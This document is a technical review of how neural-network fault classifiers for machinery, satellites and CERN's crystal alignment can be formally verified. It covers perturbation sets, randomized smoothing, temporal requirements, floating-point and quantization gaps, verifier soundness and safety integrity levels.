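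The verifier answered every query, proving the property for 1,134 backgrounds (56%) and finding counterexamples for the other 877. A counterexample is not necessarily a missed fire, since even a tiny drop below the original score counts, and the score may still be high enough to trigger an alarm. The property also allows some drops, because it compares each intensity only with the original one. A score that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.7 satisfies it.

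For blur, Refaeli and colleagues required the score to stay above the alarm threshold, so every counterexample is a missed fire, at least in the model. With four parameters and a limit of four hours per query, the verifier proved the property for 548 backgrounds, found counterexamples for 212 and ran out of time on 1,251. A proof took more than two hours on average, while a counterexample took 44 seconds.

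Proof may add little to testing when there is only one parameter. An engineer can test 1,000 evenly spaced values in far less time than the verifier's average of 226 seconds, and would probably miss little between them. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a set of slides from the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, lists this kind of dense coverage among the options for simple systems. With four parameters, the same spacing takes a trillion tests. Proof is therefore most useful when there are several parameters, but the verifier usually ran out of time in those cases.

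A developer who cannot write a formula for a disturbance can train a network to generate the disturbance. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a network steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The guarantee covers only images that the second network can generate. Refaeli and colleagues checked that their blur-generating network's errors were smaller than the sensor's noise, but they have not yet formally verified that network.

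### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for networks that are too large for a verifier, because it needs only their outputs. The software makes many copies of a window, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every reading and runs the network on each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most common grade. If this grade has probability p under the noise, it cannot change for any signal within the Euclidean distance

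r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

The formula follows from a bound that Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, state for smoothed scores. If the signal moves by a distance d, the probability of the grade can fall at most to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

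The grade stays the most common one while this is above one half, which means while d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With noise of 0.1 and a top-grade probability of 0.9, the radius is 0.1 × 1.28 = 0.128. This radius limits the combined error across the whole window, so one reading may be off by 0.128 if all the others are exact. If the error is the same size in each of 630 readings, each may be off by 0.128/√630, or about 0.005.

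The guaranteed radius is a twentieth of the size of the noise the software added. The guarantee covers the worst disturbance within that radius, while p measures how the network handles larger random noise. The software has to estimate p, which is the probability that a noisy copy gets the same grade. If 900 of 1,000 copies do, it can be 99.9% confident only that p is above roughly 0.87, which reduces the radius to about 0.11. More noise would increase the radius if p stayed the same, but it also hides mild faults.

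The limit per reading is so low because the noise varies independently in 630 directions. If the software instead adds the same random offset to every reading in a copy, only one number varies, and the formula applies to that number. If the top grade again has a probability of 0.9, the guarantee covers a constant offset of up to 0.128 in all 630 readings, 25 times as much as before, but it covers only constant offsets. The same method works for drift, and for scale errors if the software varies the logarithm of the scale.

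### Sets of grades instead of a single grade

Conformal prediction returns a set of grades that includes the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The developer checks the probability the network gave to the true grade in each of a separate collection of labelled windows. Suppose that probability was at least 12% in 95% of the windows. In service, the software then reports every grade with a probability of 12% or more. If the probabilities are 8% for "no C", 48% for C1, 43% for C2 and 1% for C3, the set is C1 and C2, and a cautious operator would act on C2.

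A disturbance could push the true grade's probability below 12%, so the robust version lowers the limit. If these are smoothed probabilities and the disturbance may be as large as half of σ, the bound on smoothed scores lowers the limit from 12% to 4.7%. The set then also includes "no C", so the operator gets a guarantee that holds under worst-case noise but a less useful answer.

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reduces the computation from around 100 noisy copies per window to one, which matters on a satellite. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes a method that also works when the smoothing uses random changes other than added noise. A developer could therefore try changes that resemble real sensor faults, but would have to show how each kind affects the probabilities.

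The 95% guarantee is an average over windows like those in the labelled collection. If fewer than 5% of these windows have a D3 fault, the guarantee can hold even if the set leaves out D3 every time that fault occurs. For urgent faults, the developer should set the limit separately for each grade.

### Distances that allow stretching in time

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two signals after matching their readings to make the total difference as small as possible. The sequences 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 have a Euclidean distance of 1.41 because their peaks are in different places. Their DTW distance is zero because DTW can match the two peaks. The warping window limits how many positions apart matched readings can be.

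Liu and colleagues published the first certificate for dynamic time warping (DTW) distance. Their method uses a variant of randomized smoothing, based on the median anomaly score of the noisy copies, to find a Euclidean radius r within which the alarm cannot change. It then draws an envelope around the original signal, from the lowest to the highest value within four readings on either side of each reading. An altered signal's distance from this envelope is never more than its DTW distance from the original, and is much easier to calculate.

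The slack of a reading is its distance to the farther edge of the envelope. Let R be the square root of the sum of the squared slacks, and M the largest slack of any reading. The certified DTW distance e is zero if r ≤ R, and otherwise

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M

This formula appears to overstate the certified distance. Its derivation assumes that the altered signal leaves the envelope at only one reading, but the signal could leave it slightly at every reading. With 100 readings, a slack of 0.1 at each, and r = 1.1, we have R = 1 and M = 0.1, and the formula gives e = 0.37. A signal that is off by 0.11 at every reading has a Euclidean distance of 1.1, yet it lies only 0.1 outside the envelope. The argument therefore supports only e = r − R, which is 0.1 here. The correction reduces the certified distances but not the number of windows that have one, because both formulas are zero in the same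 cases.

The certificate also adds less than its name suggests, because the argument shows that every signal within DTW distance e lies within the Euclidean radius r, where the guarantee already held. The argument can succeed only when the signal changes so slowly that shifting its readings in time barely alters it. Suppose a signal of 50 readings swings between −1 and 1 within every nine readings, as vibration easily does. The slack is then at least 1 per reading, and R is at least 7. With the noise of 0.5 that Liu and colleagues used, Φ⁻¹ would have to exceed 14, which no feasible number of copies could establish. Temperature or friction signals would be more suitable.

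In tests with three detectors on eight data sets, the share of windows with a non-zero certificate ranged from 11% to almost 100%. Liu and colleagues also attacked one detector with distortions of up to 1.0 in DTW distance. On one data set, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, was 0.08 without a defence, 0.76 with ordinary randomized smoothing and 0.95 with their method. The attacks were larger than the average certified distance, so the certificate does not explain the improvement, but the median and an added denoising step may.

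These detectors only separate normal from abnormal signals, and Liu and colleagues leave classification to future work. A classifier that ignores stretching in time may confuse faults that differ in timing. For example, damage to a bearing's inner ring produces impacts at a different rate from damage to its outer ring. The warping window must therefore be shorter than the timing differences that identify a fault.

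### A worse fault should never look less urgent

Robustness requires the grade to stay the same. When the fault itself gets worse, the grade should be free to rise but not to fall. Applied to graded faults, the wildfire property becomes:

if x′ shows a worse case of the same fault than x, then level(x′) ≥ level(x)

with normal as level 0. This rule is an inference from work on related properties, which does not state it for urgency levels. The closest precedents estimate remaining life. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, formalized and verified such a monotonicity requirement for a convolutional network. They checked it around the points of a test set, because the global version was too hard to verify efficiently.

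For reaction-wheel faults A and B, "worse" means a larger rise in average friction, because Longuet and colleagues set the level by that rise. A threshold on the average automatically satisfies the rule, as long as the preprocessing measures the rise correctly.

Faults C and D need a definition of "worse" for histograms. The regions that Marabou proved for the fault C network suggest that larger jumps mean higher urgency. A histogram h′ is worse than h if, for every bin, the share of jumps in that bin or above is at least as large in h′ as in h. For example, a histogram with 40%, 35% and 25% in its three bins is worse than one with 50%, 30% and 20%. This definition ignores the number of jumps, which the histogram does not record.

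A verifier can check the rule with two copies of the network, one for h and one for h′. It searches for a pair in which h′ is worse but gets a lower grade. With four grades, it must rule out six combinations in which h′ gets the lower one. Together the two copies have 20 hidden units and at most about a million on-off patterns, so the search looks feasible. Ladner and colleagues report that the older standard format for such problems could not express a property that applies one network several times, but a version released in 2026 can.

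The result would hold for every histogram, not just those near a recorded series. If the network assigns level 2 to a wheel's histogram, it would assign at least level 2 to every worse one. The developer still has to measure accuracy, because a network that always outputs level 1 also obeys the rule. Checking each network separately is not enough either. As a D2 fault grows, the preprocessing might assign some of its jumps to the C histogram, and the classifier might then output C1.

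The rule also assumes that a worse fault produces a stronger signal. This is not always true of bearing damage, because the edges of a damaged spot sometimes wear smooth and the vibration falls for a while. Maintenance engineers have to identify which measurements always rise as a fault develops.

A developer can encourage monotonicity in training or build it into the model. *Degradation Modeling and Prognostic Analysis Under Unknown Failure Modes* (2024) reports that penalizing an LSTM whenever its estimate of remaining life moved the wrong way raised the measure of monotonicity from 0.60 to 0.79 and the typical error by 7%. The penalty is useful but does not guarantee monotonicity. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes a model whose structure makes it monotone under stated conditions, though its developers did not use a solver to prove this. For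 the reaction wheels, a developer could similarly calculate one severity score, with non-negative weights on the shares of jumps above each bin, and compare it with three thresholds. This classifier would obey the rule by construction, but it might be less accurate.

### Whether to assume an attacker

An engineer who expects only natural disturbances can ignore a combination of errors that would occur once in 10¹⁸⁹ windows, but an attacker would look for that combination. Whether norm-bounded sets are excessive therefore depends partly on whether an attacker could alter the signal.

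Attacks on fault diagnosis have worked in experiments. Pozdnyakov and colleagues attacked networks for process plants, and an attack by Liu and colleagues cut an undefended detector's F1 score from 0.68 to 0.08. They assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector and has unlimited computing power. The attacker may want to hide a fault or cause a false alarm, which could be just as useful to the attacker if it shuts down a plant.

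An attacker with that much access does not have to keep changes within ε. The Stuxnet malware, which sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, hid its activity by replaying recordings of normal readings. A perfectly robust classifier would correctly grade such a recording as normal. Authenticated sensors, or a second measurement that the attacker cannot reach, would help more than a proof of robustness.

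Attackers can also interfere before the classifier enters service. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) considers an attacker who has access to the training data or supply chain of a power grid's fault-detection model, and whose aims include suppressing real alarms. In a backdoor attack, the network learns to behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. A proof of local robustness around normal signals does not rule out a backdoor whose trigger lies outside the set of perturbations the proof covers.

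This evidence shows what an attacker with access could do, but not how often attackers get access. Someone who can change a reaction wheel's readings on board a satellite probably has easier ways to disable the satellite. A power grid with thousands of remote sensors is more exposed. It makes sense to assume an attacker where outsiders could write to the sensor network or supply training data, but in those cases a norm-bounded proof is only a small part of the defence.

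### Data that would settle the choice

For a given machine, measurements can settle much of the dispute. An engineer can mount a calibrated second sensor next to the one in service for a few months and subtract one signal from the other. Fitting an offset, a drift, a scale error and a delay to the differences shows how large each gets. The remainder is noise, which may be correlated from one reading to the next, as it is in CERN's crystal-alignment signals.

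Suppose the scale is off by up to 2%, the offset is up to 0.05 and the remaining noise stays below 0.01. The perturbation set could then be

x_k = (1 + a)·s_k + b + e_k, with |a| ≤ 0.02, |b| ≤ 0.05 and |e_k| ≤ 0.01

If the readings lie between −1 and 1, a plain L∞ set would need ε = 0.08 to cover all these disturbances. It would then also include signals from any fault that adds isolated impacts of 0.05. The combined set excludes most such signals, because the scale error and the offset can't produce an isolated impact and the noise is too small to do so. It still allows small disturbances that nobody thought of.

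A developer can get the length of gaps from communication logs and the delays from time stamps. The sensor's manufacturer may already have a model of the disturbance, as in the wildfire project, where laboratory measurements confirmed the manufacturer's description of the blur. Windmann and colleagues chose the maximum severities in their sensor-fault benchmark for comparability, not from how often faults occur in the field, but a developer can replace them with values from the machine's own records.

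The developer should keep some of the recordings out of the fitting and use them to check the finished set. If 300 independent disturbances all fall inside the set, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of future disturbances that will fall outside it, as long as the sensor keeps ageing in the same way. The developer also needs recordings of neighbouring urgency levels, because if the set around a D2 signal includes real D3 signals, no classifier can be both correct and robust there. In that case, the operator needs a better sensor or has to treat the two levels as one.

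## Whether a proof about the network covers the whole system

A perturbation set built from sensor recordings describes raw readings, but a verifier usually starts at the network's input, after preprocessing has changed those readings. Operators act on the grades the deployed pipeline produces, usually several in a row, so a proof about the network helps them only if someone connects it to the rest of the system.

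Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, use the term "embedding gap" for the distance between the quantities engineers care about and the numbers a network receives. They bridge it with three claims, which for a fault classifier would be:

- The network gives the same grade to every input in a certain set.
- Preprocessing turns every disturbed signal into an input in that set.
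- With those grades, the surrounding software does what the operator needs, such as raising an alarm in time.

A verifier proves a claim about the network's behavior on a given set of inputs, but not that the set includes every input preprocessing can produce. In the reaction-wheel study, that second claim remained unproved because the envelope around ten histograms only estimated preprocessing's possible outputs. A set that is too large can yield counterexamples that could never occur in the system. For example, if a network receives "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, a verifier normally allows every value in between, so it may report a counterexample at 0.97, a value the network would never receive.

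### A classifier that helps to align crystals

Fink and colleagues examined the whole pipeline of CERN's crystal-alignment classifier. As a crystal rotates, one monitor records radiation next to the crystal and another at the absorber. When the crystal channels stray particles into the absorber, the first signal usually falls and the second rises sharply. At some other angles the crystal traps particles less effectively, and the network should grade these as "partial well". Experts labelled 1,689 windows from hundreds of scans. The network has two convolutional layers and grades 93.9% of 296 test windows correctly.

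The two signals have two main sources of disturbance. Electronic noise affects each monitor separately, while fluctuations in the beam affect both at once. Fink and colleagues therefore let reading t of channel c change to

x_{t,c} + σ_c · (a·u_t + b·v_{t,c}), with every u and v between −1 and 1

Here σ_c is the channel's standard deviation within the window, u_t is the shared disturbance, and v_{t,c} is the channel's own noise. The main tests used a = 0.10 and b = 0.02, which the researchers chose from recorded signals as a cautious upper limit on plausible noise.

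Each reading can thus move by up to 0.12 standard deviations, but the gap between the two channels can change by only 0.04, because the shared part of the movement cancels. A plain L∞ set with a limit of 0.12 would allow the gap to change by 0.24. The difference between 0.04 and 0.24 probably matters a great deal here, because channeling makes the two signals move in opposite directions.

### Inputs that no signal can produce

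Before the network grades a window, the software normalizes each channel:

N(x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

It then adds zeros at the start of any window shorter than 630 readings. After normalization, every channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whatever the original signal was.

If a channel has only three readings, 1, 2 and 3, normalization turns them into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. An attack on the network alone could raise the middle value to 0.1, but no signal could produce that input, because its mean would be 0.03 and a normalized window always has a mean of 0. A real disturbance changes all the normalized values together. If the last reading rises from 3 to 4, the normalized window becomes −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34. Fink and colleagues prove that, unless the signal is constant, every L∞ set around a normalized window contains impossible inputs, however small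 its limit.

Normalization also makes the classifier immune to some disturbances. If a sensor error adds a constant to a whole channel or multiplies it by a positive constant, the normalized window stays the same. An attack computed without normalization can therefore indicate weaknesses that the pipeline doesn't have.

To measure the effect, the researchers ran attacks that took different parts of the pipeline into account. They then put each counterexample back through the deployed pipeline and discarded those that broke the limits or no longer changed the grade. Robust accuracy is the share of test windows that the classifier grades correctly and for which an attack finds no counterexample. (The formula Fink and colleagues give counts every window whose grade the attack could not change, so it may include a few stable but wrong grades.)

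| Attack program and what it took into account | Robust accuracy reported by the attack | Robust accuracy after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Foolbox, network input only | 9.5% | 76.7% |
| Foolbox, preprocessing but not the shared noise | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Foolbox, preprocessing and shared noise | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| ART, normalization held fixed | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| ART, padding ignored | 71.6% | 91.9% |
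| ART, preprocessing and shared noise | 83.8% | 83.8% |

Most of the counterexamples behind the 9.5% figure either cannot occur or have no effect on the deployed pipeline, but a developer who saw only that figure would probably abandon the classifier. A proof attempt would have the same problem, because a verifier working on the normalized values would also find these counterexamples.

All the figures in the table are upper estimates, because an attack can miss counterexamples. The programs Foolbox and ART ran the same kind of attack with the same settings but disagreed on about 13 of the 296 windows. The share of windows proved robust could therefore be much lower than 79.4%.

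The checked figures of 66.9% and 76.7% are lower than the 79.4% from the full method. Either the full method missed many valid counterexamples or, more likely, some of the counterexamples behind the checked figures were invalid. Fink and colleagues describe the check as covering the padding and the limit for each channel. A check of those alone would let through disturbances that push the two channels further apart than shared noise allows.

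### Fine-tuning against the attack

The researchers then continued training the network on disturbed windows generated by the attack. This adversarial fine-tuning improved robust accuracy at every disturbance size:

| Shared and separate noise limits | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
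| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

The last row shows a gain of 18.6 percentage points, but the disturbance there is twice as large as the one the researchers consider a cautious limit. At that limit, the gain is about seven points. The improvement on undisturbed windows is a single window, so it shows only that fine-tuning did no obvious harm.

Training and testing also used the same type of attack. A network can learn to resist one type and still be vulnerable to another, so some of the gain might disappear if a different attack were used for testing. Fink and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous alignment remains challenging because attacks still succeed after fine-tuning.

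They did not attempt a proof for the pipeline. Normalizing a window involves squares, a square root and division by a quantity that depends on the readings. A verifier needs valid bounds for each of these operations, and many verifiers lack them. An attack only has to follow the gradient of the output, which is easy to calculate through the same operations.

### One disturbance, many wrong grades

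The alignment software grades a new window each time a reading arrives. Two successive full windows share 629 of their 630 readings, so a disturbance that changes one grade can easily change the next.

Fink and colleagues demonstrated this on one recorded scan. They looked for a single disturbance that would lower the probability of "channeling" in windows 190 to 205 while keeping every reading within the limits of the main tests. The disturbance changed the grades in that stretch to "partial well". The probabilities moved smoothly, as they might in a normal scan, so an operator looking at the curve would have had little reason to suspect an error. Runs of wrong grades are therefore possible, but one chosen scan doesn't show how often natural noise causes them.

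This weakens the safeguard of waiting for several matching grades before acting, because sixteen overlapping windows may contain little more evidence than one. Robust accuracy does not reveal the problem, because it counts each window separately. It is the same whether ten wrong grades are scattered over ten scans or occur in a row at the best crystal angle, although only the consecutive errors would make the operator miss that angle.

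The researchers also show that whether a given run of wrong grades can continue for one more window is an ordinary robustness question. The earlier disturbance is fixed, so only the newest reading in each channel can still vary, which makes the question much smaller. However, the answer applies only to that earlier disturbance, and a different one might cause a longer run.

### Requirements about a run of grades

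Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements about how signals behave over time. Its basic operators are "always" (G) and "eventually" (F), each with an optional time limit. The requirement that a sustained fault is eventually reported could be written as

G( G_[0,3] fault → F_[0,6] report )

If a fault is present in four successive windows, the classifier must report it at least once in the first of those windows or the six that follow it. The developer has to choose both numbers. A limit of six windows may be acceptable for a slowly wearing bearing but far too long for one that is overheating.

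STL also measures by how much a run meets or misses a requirement. Each window has a margin by which the correct grade wins, which is negative if another grade wins. "Always correct" depends on the smallest margin in the run, and "eventually correct" on the largest.

Verifying each window separately is enough for an "always" requirement, because a single wrong grade violates it. For an "eventually" requirement, separate proofs can be too pessimistic, because a disturbance might be able to flip the grade of any one window but not of all the windows at once.

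Suppose, for example, that a simple classifier reports a fault whenever friction rises from one reading to the next. The readings are 1.00, 1.15 and 1.30, and each may be off by up to 0.1. There are two overlapping windows, with margins

m₁ = x₂ − x₁ and m₂ = x₃ − x₂

Taken separately, both margins can fall to −0.05, so neither window is robust. But a low m₁ needs a low x₂, and a low m₂ needs a high one. Splitting the range of x₂ at 1.15 settles the matter:

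- If x₂ is at least 1.15, then m₁ is at least 1.15 − 1.10 = 0.05.
- If x₂ is at most 1.15, then m₂ is at least 1.20 − 1.15 = 0.05.

At least one window therefore reports the fault under every allowed disturbance, although a count of robust windows would give zero out of two.

*Verifying STL Properties of Sliding-Window Neural Classifiers under Adversarial Perturbations*, by Fink, Fernandez Adiego and Joost-Pieter Katoen, uses STL to study the robustness of neural classifiers with sliding windows. It was accepted for a workshop on formal requirements and AI, according to RWTH Aachen's *Paper at RExAI 2026*. In principle, a verifier could handle STL requirements in the same way as the example, by bounding the margins over the perturbation set and using those bounds to evaluate the temporal requirement. If the smallest possible result is positive, the requirement holds. If the bounds leave the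 answer open, the verifier can split the perturbation set and try again.

For a network as large as the crystal classifier, this could take far too long. Its two convolutional layers contain 630 × (256 + 160), or about 262,000, ReLU units for a full window. Fink and colleagues' earlier review of neural controllers put the limit of the best verifiers at tens of thousands of units. If a verifier had to treat sixteen windows as separate copies of the network, it would have to handle about 4.2 million.

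A requirement with a time limit at least keeps the problem finite. According to the review, some temporal properties can be rewritten as ordinary statements about inputs and outputs. This rewriting is harder when the network controls the machine, because each output changes the next readings and the verifier also needs a model of the machine. A classifier that only advises avoids this complication unless people act on its grades during the run.

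### The network that runs is not quite the one verified

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 when calculated from left to right, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. In 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1. The order of operations also matters, since 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 equals 1 in both formats. Cordeiro and colleagues call the resulting difference between the verified model and the running program the implementation gap.

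Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding errors can invalidate a robustness proof. They found inputs that refuted a complete verifier's robustness claims.

How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier whose code had been formally verified. It calculates a constant L that limits how fast the margin can change, and certifies a grade if the margin exceeds L·ε. For three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found counterexamples to the certificates only for disturbances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With 16-bit arithmetic, they appeared at disturbances of 0.0004 to 0.009. At the disturbance sizes normally used to test these networks, a search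 among ordinary images found no counterexamples.

Murray then tampered with the network for handwritten digits by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but the large numbers magnify the rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. After a similar change to a network for small colour photographs, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

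His remedy is to require a larger margin, one that exceeds L·ε plus an allowance for the most that rounding could change the result anywhere in the perturbation set. If the margin is 0.5 and L·ε is 0.4, an allowance of 0.00001 makes no difference, but an allowance of 0.2 would rightly block the certificate. The new check takes milliseconds per input, and most of the networks he tested lose few certificates under it. It covers fully connected ReLU networks, the type used for the reaction wheels.

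The order of operations is harder to control. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with a hidden unit that detects how the computer adds numbers and then switches the network to wrong answers. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another was 0.11% accurate when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it classified them in batches of ten on the same graphics processor. All eight verifiers tested, including β-CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on, missed the unit that detected precision and the best-hidden unit that detected order.

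These results require someone to have tampered with the weights. In an honestly trained network, 32-bit rounding error is tiny compared with sensor noise and could change the grade only if the top two grades were already almost tied. Accounting for rounding matters most when the weights come from an outside supplier or the device uses low-precision arithmetic.

### Quantized networks

Small devices often store weights as 8-bit integers to save memory and power. This quantization changes the network far more than ordinary rounding does. If the weights of the reaction-wheel network for fault C lie between −1 and 1, rounding them to 256 evenly spaced levels can change each weight by up to 0.0039.

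The shares in a histogram add up to 1, so the input to each hidden unit is also off by at most 0.0039. The output layer combines ten of these units using weights that are slightly wrong too. If no hidden value exceeds 1 and the constants are exact, the gap between two scores can change by up to about 0.16. In the earlier example, C1 scored 2.1 and C2 scored 2.0, so quantization alone could change that grade. The worst case is unlikely, but a proof for the original network would not rule it out.

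The developer should therefore verify the quantized network itself. Cordeiro and colleagues note that this requires methods such as integer programming, which differ from those of mainstream verifiers. A quantized network is less accurate than the original but easier to reproduce exactly, because integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided that no number becomes too large for its format.

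Converting the network to another file format, merging its layers for speed or choosing a different convolution routine can also change the result. In their review, Fink and colleagues note that model checking the code on its final platform can reveal translation errors that a check of the design would miss, but in their experience model checking does not work for large or deep networks. Running a large set of recorded windows through the original and deployed versions and comparing the scores is much easier, but it cannot prove that the two always agree.

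### When the verifier is wrong

In the 2025 verification competition, a false proof could go unnoticed unless another verifier found a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues checked counterexamples by running them on standard software.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to have known counterexamples. For half of the training examples, they chose a disturbed input nearby and taught the network to misclassify it, while training it to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, which left 206 in 26 small networks.

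For one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs of robustness in all nine cases. Both used the same library to calculate bounds, and its method was valid only if the regions averaged in a pooling layer didn't overlap. In this network, they did. The developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou also produced false proofs, for transformers and for a network with smooth activation functions. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but the cause remains unknown.

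Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if they share code. A robustness estimate based on attacks can also be far from the truth, since thousands of search steps from a thousand starting points found none of the hidden counterexamples.

None of the verifiers gave a false proof for the ordinary fully connected ReLU networks. This is mildly reassuring for the reaction-wheel study, which used Marabou on networks of this kind. But the test contained only 31 hidden counterexamples for such networks, and in most of those cases the verifiers gave no answer.

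### Proofs that another program can check

A more general safeguard is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that verifying a mature verifier directly would be nearly infeasible, but that a small checker can be verified.

Marabou can produce such proofs. Each one is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem, with a short calculation at the end of every branch. The earlier example with two sensors, both between 0.4 and 0.6, needed one split. In the branch where x₁ is at least x₂, the margin is −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5. The proof for this branch consists of two multipliers, 1 for the limit x₁ ≤ 0.6 and 3 for the limit x₂ ≥ 0.4. The checker multiplies and adds:

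−x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.6 + 3 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1

The margin is positive, so this branch contains no counterexample. In the other branch, setting both multipliers to 1 gives a margin of at least 0.3. The checker must also confirm that the two branches cover every case. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the split or the multipliers.

The main drawback of these proofs is their size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to remove unnecessary steps from Marabou's proofs, which made them about ten times smaller on several benchmarks. Size should not be an obstacle for the reaction-wheel networks, because the proof tree for ten hidden units has at most 1,024 final branches.

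A proof checker can contain errors too. Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have written another in Imandra, a language that supports formal proofs. It uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly. Even a perfect checker confirms only that the given property holds for the given network. It cannot detect that the developer normalized the signal differently in service or chose a perturbation set that omits drift.

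### Pipelines that are easier to verify

Developers can avoid some of these gaps by designing the pipeline for verification. Fink and colleagues note that verifiers typically support preprocessing steps that are affine (multiplying by constants and adding constants) or piecewise linear (affine within each of several regions).

The simplest change is to normalize every window with the same mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, taken from the training data. For one reading x, the calculation then merges into the network's first layer:

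w · (x − μ₀)/σ₀ + b = (w/σ₀) · x + (b − w·μ₀/σ₀)

A verifier can treat the result as an ordinary network that takes raw readings. The two-channel noise at CERN is also affine, so an extra layer could represent it.

Fixed normalization lets sensor offsets and scale errors reach the network. A compromise is to subtract each window's own mean and divide by a constant. This removes any constant offset, and the step stays linear because the mean is a weighted sum of the readings. Only scale errors remain, and the developer can include those in the perturbation set.

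Normalizing each window by its own standard deviation may be a poor choice for grading urgency levels. If a worse fault only makes the vibration twice as strong, both windows look identical after normalization, and no network could tell the levels apart. This matters less in crystal alignment, where the grade depends mainly on the shape of the signals.

Fully fixed normalization would also simplify proofs about runs of grades. At present, each new reading changes the mean and standard deviation, which changes every value the network receives. If both were constants, the convolutional filters would give the same results for readings that overlapping windows share, apart from a few at the edges of each window. A proof covering sixteen windows would then involve about 268,000 units instead of 4.2 million. That is still too many for today's verifiers, so the developer would also need a smaller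 network.

Many useful features are piecewise-linear. A verifier that supports ReLU can handle an absolute value, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), and the larger of two numbers, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). The reaction-wheel histograms, however, change discontinuously with the size of the jumps, since a tiny change can move a jump from one bin to the next. If two bins meet at 0.5, a scale error of 2% turns a jump of 0.495 into about 0.505 and moves its entire share to the next bin.

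A developer could instead divide each jump between the two nearest bins according to its distance from their centres. With centres at 0.4 and 0.6, the same scale error would move only about 5% of the jump's share from one bin to the other. This would make the histogram easier to verify and less sensitive to scale errors. The search for changepoints would still need its own argument, because noise can add or remove a jump.

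Better tools could reduce mistakes in connecting these parts. Cordeiro and colleagues describe Vehicle, a language in which developers write a requirement in physical units and specify how to convert those units to network inputs. The software then generates the verifier's query. This prevents mismatches, such as a query that uses a different σ₀ from the one in service, as long as the deployed program takes its constants from the same source.

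Whether such redesigns are worthwhile depends on how much they reduce accuracy, which developers can measure by training the original and redesigned versions on the same data. Fink and colleagues report no version of the crystal classifier with fixed normalization, so it is still unknown how much accuracy that pipeline would lose if it were made verifiable.

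## What standards and regulators ask for before deployment

As of early December 2026, none of the main safety standards, aviation proposals or EU laws required a mathematical proof that a fault classifier is robust. Several called for robustness without naming a method or a threshold. Most also made approval easier for classifiers that were allowed to decide less. The lack of a proof requirement matters to developers because redesigning a pipeline for verification costs money and may reduce accuracy.

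### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants. Engineers work out how much a safety function, such as a pump's temperature trip, must reduce the risk, then assign it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. If the function has to act no more than once a year, the SIL sets an upper limit on the average probability that it fails when needed. The last column of the table uses the 3/n rule to show how many error-free trials would support that limit with 95% confidence.

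| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction | Error-free trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 30,000 |

For functions that act more often or continuously, the levels instead limit the rate of dangerous failures to one per 100,000 hours for SIL 1 and one per 100 million hours for SIL 4.

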